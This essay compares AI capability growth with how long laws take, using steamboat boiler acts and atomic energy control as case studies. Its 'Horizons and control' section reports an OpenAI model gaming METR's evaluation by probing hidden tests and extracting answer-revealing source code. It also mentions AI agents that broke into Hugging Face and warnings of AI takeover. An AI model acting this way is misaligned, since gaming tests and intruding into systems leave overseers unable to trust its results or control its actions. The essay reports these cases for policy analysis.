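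OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks inside the company rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Very roughly, these figures imply that agents in October had a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task, although METR had put the best model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring.

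The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this gap as evidence that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do. He also thinks the gap is growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Naam has a strong case on the level of the agents' horizon, but OpenAI's figures are less favourable to him on its rate of growth. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's original trend. Both findings can be true if agents' occasional success on long tasks is growing faster than their reliability on short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the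 agents, which would distort any comparison between months.

### Robots with bodies

METR's tasks all take place on a computer, and robots may not be improving at the same rate. Developers trained language models on an enormous stock of text, but nobody had compiled a comparable record of how people use their hands. Robots can practise at high speed only in simulation, and physical practice wears out their parts. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

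Robots have improved a lot since 2015, when the American military's research agency held the finals of its DARPA Robotics Challenge. The winner needed about 45 minutes to do eight tasks, such as turning a valve and climbing stairs, and several of its rivals fell over. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training, though they made mistakes. In November 2025 the company Figure said its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The robots' forearms broke more often than any other part.

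These are the companies' own accounts, and robots have had about a year to improve since then. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a much harder test of general ability than factory work, because a factory can arrange the same parts in the same place every time. Robotics has no measure as well established as METR's, so nobody can say with much confidence how its pace of progress compares with software's.

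If robots are improving more slowly, legislators have longer to write rules for machines that lift, drive or carry weapons. A manufacturer also has to build and deliver every robot, whereas a company can start a thousand more copies of a program in minutes. But slow progress in robotics would give legislators little extra time to regulate software, which can do harm without a body, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

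### Forecasts and their record

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec also predicted that general-purpose robots would reach roughly the level of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He based these dates on computing power, and estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Computing power grew faster than he expected, and a single high-end AI chip now exceeds that number of simple operations. But robots have taken longer. Nobody was selling the versatile household robot he had expected by 2010, and his later dates look doubtful for physical abilities. Some of the abilities he expected last, such as abstract reasoning, have already appeared in systems that cannot handle physical objects.

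Driverless cars have a similar history. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Neither happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had said and only in Phoenix. A legislature that had trusted these forecasts might have passed a detailed driverless-car code years before there was anything to regulate.

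Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of change. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Some current forecasts leave almost no time to legislate. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to 12 months. If that happens, no ordinary statute proposed today will matter. OpenAI's own target is less extreme. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

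Naam expects much slower progress, while one of METR's authors gave an intermediate forecast in 2025. According to Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025), the author thought AI might take on months-long projects by the early 2030s if the seven-month trend continued, but warned against extrapolating naively.

Large surveys of AI researchers are not much use for deciding when to pass a law, because the answers shift by decades with the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues combined the answers of 2,778 researchers and found an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey conducted a year earlier had given 2060. When the researchers were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved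 to 2116.

### How long a law takes

The time a law takes is easier to measure, because law-making produces dated documents. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety and health standards the federal workplace regulator issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. The office blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the amount of evidence that courts demand. The regulator already had its powers, so these figures do not include the time Congress took to grant them.

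The European Union usually takes about a year and a half to two years to turn a European Commission proposal into law, and companies often have another year or more to comply. Contested laws take longer. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, the Union adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018. France's data regulator imposed the first very large fine under it, €50 million on Google, in January 2019. Measured from the proposal to that fine, the regulation's lead time, *L*, was seven years.

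The average time the United States Congress takes to pass a bill can be misleadingly short. Bills lapse if they do not pass within a two-year Congress, and only a few per cent become law. The average covers only those, and may leave out time spent on earlier versions that failed. Congress can also act very fast when an emergency is obvious. In March 1933, with the banks already shut, it received and passed an emergency banking bill in a single day, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening.

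A statute may also leave most of the work to an agency. In February 2008 an American law required the Department of Transportation to write a rule on rear visibility in cars within three years, to stop drivers from reversing over children. The department issued the rule in 2014, and carmakers did not have to fit rear-view cameras to every new car until May 2018. The process took ten years, even though the technology was simple and the children's deaths were not in dispute.

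Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, wants faster law for AI. She points to a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to publish safety standards. The rear-camera law is a reason to doubt that a deadline alone will work. Kornbluh's answer is for Congress to write default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as it once did for hazardous waste.

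### An illustration

Suppose a law has to be working by the time the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. This threshold is arbitrary, and the comparison is an illustration rather than a forecast. Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings (16 × 2<sup>7</sup> = 2,048). That would take 28 months, until July 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 49 months, until April 2030, if it doubles every seven.

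If a law proposed in December 2026 follows the timeline of the European Union's AI Act, taking 39 months to come into force and 63 to become enforceable, it will be in force in March 2030 and enforceable in March 2032.

The starting point is disputable, so the table also shows results for a horizon of only three hours in October 2026, which OpenAI's figures for its own research roughly imply. This alternative starts seven months later and requires more than two extra doublings.

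| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached | Law in force, March 2030 | Law enforceable, March 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | July 2028 | 20 months late | 44 months late |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | April 2030 | 1 month early | 23 months late |
| 3 hours, October 2026 | 4 months | about December 2029 | about 3 months late | about 27 months late |
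| 3 hours, October 2026 | 7 months | about April 2032 | about 25 months early | about 1 month early |

The law becomes enforceable in time only with the lower starting point and the slower growth, and then with about a month to spare. With the 16-hour start, the doubling time would have to be longer than ten months. The law fares better if it only has to enter into force in time, which may matter if companies obey it before anyone can punish them for breaking it.

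On the fastest line, legislators would have had to propose the law by April 2023 for it to be enforceable by July 2028. That was one month after OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes. Hardly anyone then could have said what a law for year-long tasks should contain, a rather severe case of the Collingridge dilemma.

Long extrapolations also produce implausible numbers. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it exceeds four million hours by March 2032, or about two thousand working years. Growth will probably slow before then, though nobody knows when. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of that conclusion.

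### Horizons and control

A 2,000-hour horizon would mean that a model had an even chance of finishing a well-specified task that takes a person a year. A horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nobody could tell from it whether people could stop the model either, because a system can outperform people and still be under their control. For example, anyone can close a chess program that beats every human player.

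Control also depends on what a model does when its instructions get in the way, and METR's curve is a poor guide to that because a single figure in hours does not record it. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The model hid code in its submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. For anyone worried about control, the cheating is the more important finding, because the model broke the rules of its task to get a better score.

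Rising ability can still make control harder. People have fewer occasions to check the work of a model that needs no help for a year, and a more capable model may get round a barrier that stopped its predecessor. But people can also improve their means of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face began. If it had raised the alert within an hour, OpenAI could have stopped the agents that day, even though they would have been just as capable.

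## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

In 1838 Congress passed the first federal safety law in the United States, which covered steamboat boilers. The law worked so badly that Congress had to write another in 1852. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian of technology John G. Burke argues that public anger over deaths from boiler explosions and the efforts of people who understood science and engineering gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi agree that the second law reduced explosions, but they dispute Burke's premise that unregulated steamboats were a failure. They had yearly traffic figures, which Burke lacked.

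### The first explosions

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion came on 9 June 1816, during the *Washington*'s trial run near Marietta, Ohio. A year later Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to investigate the danger. The panel could not say why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The council sent these recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Both ideas were sound, and the Act of 1852 included versions of them.

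After the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines. Its members knew almost nothing about boilers, and the proposal failed. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several states followed. But the boats crossed state lines, so only Congress could regulate the whole trade.

### Why boilers burst

A typical boiler on the western rivers, the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across. Two flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water inside. The steam stretched the wall of the cylinder with a stress of roughly

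stress = *p* × *r* / *t*

where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, in a boiler of that width with walls a quarter of an inch thick, the stress is about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Good iron could bear several times as much. But if rust ate away half the thickness the stress doubled, and very hot iron lost much of its strength.

Boilers ran low on water mostly when the boat was stopped. The pump that fed them ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fires going to save time on departure. The water then sank below the tops of the flues, and without water to cool it, the exposed metal overheated. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

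An engineer checked the water level in a boiler by opening small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights. The U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce found in 1840 that foaming water could make the reading wrong by as much as six inches. Many engineers had apprenticed for only a few months, and some overloaded the safety valves to get more pressure.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis. US Deadly Events' *1830 — Feb 24, steamboat Helen McGregor boiler explosion* lists estimates ranging from about 30 to 60 deaths. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, had just started its own inquiry but could afford little more than a questionnaire. Ingham offered the institute money, and Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the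 work, asked for about $1,500. This became the first federal grant for private research.

Bache's team built a small glass boiler, so that they could see the water, and a larger one of iron. They blew up others in an abandoned quarry. They then worked through the popular explanations:

- Some people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. The team found that the water did not split.
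- Others thought that fresh water entering a boiler full of overheated steam flashed into steam itself and burst the boiler. In the experiments the pressure fell instead, and it fell further the more water they added.
- Rivermen held that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team raised the pressure in a boiler slowly, and it exploded anyway.

They also confirmed that metal left uncovered by water grew weaker as it heated and cooled. Burke, quoted by a reader in the forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, adds that gauge cocks did not show the true water level and that a glass tube was much more reliable. French law required alloy plugs that were meant to melt and give warning if a boiler got too hot. The tests showed that these plugs were unreliable because steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy. Bache enclosed the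 alloy in a tube to prevent this. A separate group under the chemist Walter Johnson measured how iron and copper lost strength with heat.

The Institute reported to the House in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Few people on the rivers read the reports, because only 500 copies were printed apart from the version in the Institute's journal. In 1840 the Senate committee still attributed many explosions partly to spray turning instantly to steam inside an overheated boiler, very close to the theory the experiments had refuted. The findings reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from them.

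### The Act of 1838

The House had been delaying a Senate bill when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. Counts of the dead range from 120 to more than 180. Congress passed the bill within three months.

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboats to have a new licence from 1 October 1838, and owners had to have the boilers inspected every six months to keep it. A federal district judge appointed inspectors when an owner or captain applied for one. The owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and Langlois and colleagues note that these fees were his only income from the work. An inspector who failed many boats could expect fewer requests for inspections, since the Act did not stop an owner whose boat had failed from going to another inspector.

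The Act required inspectors to certify whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use" but specified no method for determining this. It did not require a pressure test, so inspectors seldom made one, the Senate committee reported. They could not see cracks around the rivets or judge the quality of the iron just by looking at a boiler. Some inspectors issued certificates without going aboard, on the captain's word that everything was in order. The law had no punishment for a false certificate, "not even the penalty of removal".

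The penalties for everyone else looked severe. An owner who ran without a licence forfeited $500, half of which went to the informer. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The same weakness limits liability law as a protection against very large disasters.

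One of the Act's safety rules may have made explosions more likely. Captains had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, or pay a $200 penalty. This released pressure, but it also used up water faster while the pump was idle, and the Senate committee warned that it could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Congress wrote the rule after the Institute's experiments, so it no longer had a good excuse for not knowing the risk.

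The committee recognized most of this less than two years after the Act passed. It proposed pressure tests, licensed engineers and punishment for dishonest inspectors, and attached a bill, which failed. Another bill, which Congress received in January 1844, would have set up boards in every port of entry to examine engineers. A bill of February 1848, reproduced in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, would have required witnesses at inspections. Neither produced the reform, and the old system stayed in place until 1852. By then, explosions had killed about 1,560 more people on the western rivers alone, a figure calculated from the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give.

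### The Act of 1852

*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. That looks too high, since the figures for the western rivers, where most explosions happened, imply 238 deaths in all of 1852. The new law had support from both parties. Western owners also wanted a better inspection system, and in return Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

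In the Act of 30 August 1852, Congress required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with cold water and pumping it up to a set pressure. They had to test high-pressure boilers at one and a half times their working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during such a test rather than exploding. Congress also required each boat to have a way to feed water to its boilers while standing still, which dealt with the main cause of overheating.

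Owners still paid for inspection, but they paid the customs collector. The Treasury paid the inspectors salaries of $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on the port. An inspector who took any other fee lost his office. One who wilfully gave a false certificate could go to prison for six months. If inspectors refused a certificate, no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed what was wrong.

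Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke after hearing witnesses under oath. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve risked a $200 penalty and 18 months in prison. Nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, oversaw the local boards.

Enforcement was uneven at first. The law took full effect on the main western rivers in January 1853 and elsewhere in March. Later that year, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most boats in its district were still not ready and that the inspectors, who said they were short of staff, had been too lenient with owners. An engineer's letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed the government was already replacing competent supervisors with men who could not stop a steamboat's engines "to save their lives". According to Mystic Seaport's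 *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the certificates became fairly uniform only by 1858. In February of that year, the *Col. Crossman* exploded on her way to St Louis, and Scientific American's *Inspectors of Steamboats* reported 25 deaths among her 200 passengers. The Act also covered only passenger boats, and exempted ferries and tugs. Congress extended inspection to freight boats in an Act of 1866.

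### How much the second Act achieved

On the western rivers, explosions killed about 1,190 people in the eight years up to the end of 1852 and about 580 in the eight years after. Travel by passengers and crew grew from 12.0 billion to 20.8 billion person-miles between the two periods, so deaths per person-mile fell by about 72%.

It would be easy to credit the Act with all of that. But the same sums, carried back to the 1830s, make the weak Act of 1838 look impressive as well:

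| Years | Federal law | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None until October 1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboats were becoming safer per mile before Congress acted, as builders improved their boilers and crews learned. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated the long-run trend, adjusting for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were, and tested whether explosions fell below that trend after each Act. They found no significant effect for the 1838 Act, but their estimate for the 1852 Act implies about 65% fewer explosions than the trend alone predicts. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, which is some reassurance that the estimate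 doesn't just reflect the general improvement.

They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. With the actual traffic, their projection gives about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual one in 1853, but less than twice by 1860. Much of the Act's effect may have been to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway, though having them sooner mattered a good deal to the people on board in those years.

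Even the 65% figure may overstate the Act's effect. In the years just before 1852, boat owners had begun to fit "doctor" pumps, which fed the boilers while a boat was standing still, as well as glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends. The Patent Office's report had also been circulating since 1849. A statistical break at 1852 can't fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the law, which itself required some of the same equipment. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may eventually have improved safety more than regulation did. That is possible, but their model can't show this because it includes no measure of the research.

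The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives a more favorable long-run figure, with steamboat deaths falling from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million over 30 years. Boats changed so much in that time that this is poor evidence about the Act. The abrupt drop in 1853 is better evidence, and the Act probably caused a large part of that drop.

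### Fourteen years between the rule and its enforcement

The five dates below are for federal law, since state laws could not follow a boat across a border.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First use of the technology | 1807, Fulton's steamboat on the Hudson |
| First recognised harm or warning | 1816, the *Washington* explosion |
| First formal proposal | 1832, a House bill for federal inspections |
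| First binding rule | October 1838, when the first Act took effect |
| Effective enforcement | 1853, when salaried inspectors began testing boilers |

The lead time of law, *L*, was about 21 years, or 36 counting from the proposal Philadelphia sent to its state legislature in 1817. Congress needed only six of the 21 years to turn a bill into a binding rule. A law was already on the books for the other 14 or so, and someone counting statutes in 1838 would have said that Congress had dealt with the problem.

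Congress did not make its boiler inspection rules work until it gave inspectors a test with a pass mark, paid them itself and made it risky for them to lie. A law that let AI developers choose and pay their own assessors, with no agreed test, might look complete, but it would repeat the arrangement of 1838.

Congress was able to correct its flawed first law, the Act of 1838, because each explosion was local. An explosion killed people on one boat and perhaps on the nearest bank, and everyone else could study the wreck and amend the law. Some AI failures are also local, including the Hugging Face intrusion. But after a loss of control there might be nobody able to amend the law, and a first attempt like the Act of 1838 would be no use.

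Boilers were also easier to regulate. The western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so inspectors in 1853 examined much the same machine that the first Act had failed to make safe. They could also trust their test, because a boiler does not behave differently during an inspection.

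## Atomic energy, 1938 to 1970

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945 and had a law governing atomic energy a year later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of the bomb, came into force only in March 1970. For the same technology, *L*, the lead time of law, therefore differs greatly between a single country and the world.

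### From a split nucleus to a bomb

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes *k* more on average, a single fission leads to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> fissions in the *n*th round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. With *k* = 2, 80 rounds would split about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. In January 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons each fission released, so nobody knew whether *k* could exceed one.

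Getting the material was the greater obstacle. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, makes up only about 0.7% of the natural metal, and ordinary chemistry can't separate it from the rest. The United States built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate it, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, the other possible explosive.

### Szilard's attempt to keep a secret

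Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard then proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected many people to call action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

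British physicists had fair reasons to ignore Szilard. Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* records the historian's view that Szilard was half crank and half visionary. No experiment supported the reactions in his patent, and he had planned to start his search with the wrong elements.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could measure the neutrons, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and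 Denmark would exchange manuscripts. By early April the Columbia group had delayed its papers, a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists had offered support.

Joliot refused. His group had waited weeks for the cable, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and reported in March that fission releases neutrons. They doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and they needed published results to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken press release also led them to think that an American group had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

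A single laboratory could defeat the plan, much as one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition. But the French also acted on wrong information, and Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another famous physicist had written to them.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back one that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. The American government would not impose secrecy, and in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Then in June two Berkeley physicists published an essential step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting through a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal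 editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors would eventually get credit for the original date. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American journals printed about fission, although it had no statute or official power behind it. Germany was defeating France at the time, and physicists who would have objected six months earlier now agreed.

The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. Weart's best example is Fermi's unpublished 1940 measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and German physicists wrongly ruled carbon out. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with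 Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) shows that both sides used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their measurements unreliable. It attributes the American success to a supply of exceptionally pure petroleum coke, from which manufacturers could make suitable graphite. If this is right, the lack of suitable graphite hindered the Germans at least as much as not knowing Fermi's result.

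Grace also wrote a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, though perhaps without much effect, because it was far behind for unrelated reasons. Secrecy could also alert other countries to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing anything about fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

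Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered most for the institutions it started. Breit's voluntary system gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but it never ended.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress received a military-backed bill to regulate atomic energy. Most of the younger atomic scientists opposed it and campaigned for civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and President Truman signed its final version on 1 August 1946.

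The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Only the Commission could lawfully own plants that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could lend material to universities for research and to hospitals for treatment, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to recall the material from anyone who broke the safety rules. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer what they mined unless the quantity was unimportant.

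Congress could work this fast because it had almost nothing to take from anyone. The army had built and guarded the plants and owned their output, so the Commission inherited a government monopoly when it took over on 1 January 1947. To regulate steamboats, Congress had needed inspectors who could stand up to hundreds of private owners.

Congress also acknowledged in the Act's opening section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time. That is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, and Congress acted on it by allowing private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of fissionable material in 1964. A legal note reproduced by CustomsMobile shows that the 1964 law left the Commission's power to regulate the material intact.

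The Act's secrecy rules stopped the United States from sharing weapons information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Britain might have done so anyway, but the Act, which was meant to keep the bomb under control, gave it another reason.

### The Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 that the bomb would lead to an arms race. That September, the US government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plans that followed, in which US officials seriously discussed giving up their atomic bombs while no other country had any.

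The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the most detailed plan. A group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote it. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries would run power stations on material that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for bombs. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no single country could seize them all if the arrangement broke down. The plan resembled the Atomic Energy Act's system of public ownership, but covered the whole world.

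Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He left mining and refining to private companies, under inspection, and added punishments. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable, lists the five offences Baruch wanted to punish, including illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of the authority's property and wilful interference with its work. No country could veto the punishment, which might include an atomic attack. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages.

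Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing stocks within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were fairly strong. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and after seeing the results the Americans could abandon it and keep their bombs and factories. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Inspectors would also have learned the locations of Soviet plants, which American bombers would need in order to attack them. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked punishments approved by a United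 Nations in which the United States and its allies had a majority.

Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see a basic conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. It is hard to see how a better-written treaty could have avoided this conflict.

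The Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that it lacked in the Commission, and it went no further.

The Baruch Plan probably never had much chance. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces Soviet documents showing that Stalin followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. American officials felt little urgency, partly because they thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run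 the Manhattan Project, doubted that the Soviet Union could make use of its low-grade uranium, and planners assumed in one war plan that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### Inspectors and the treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's group had wanted. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953 mainly to share peaceful nuclear technology. It owned no national mines or reactors and could inspect only the plants and material that governments agreed to place under its supervision.

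At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland proposed an agreement to prevent the further spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections of their civilian nuclear material in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

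This treaty avoided the dispute over stages that had blocked the Baruch Plan, because nobody had to disarm first. The superpowers, enemies in most other matters, both wanted to prevent new nuclear states. The inspections that Stalin had refused would now take place mostly in other countries.

The inspections, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and explains how each plant works. The operator keeps accounts, and inspectors measure samples, count fuel rods and compare their results with the books. For a given period they calculate

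missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The result is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. The error hardly matters in a small plant. But if a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

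Inspectors who audit declared material can still miss an undeclared plant. In the 1980s Iraq, a member of the treaty, secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited its declared sites. If the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

### The dates for two clocks

| Date | United States | International |
|---|---|---|
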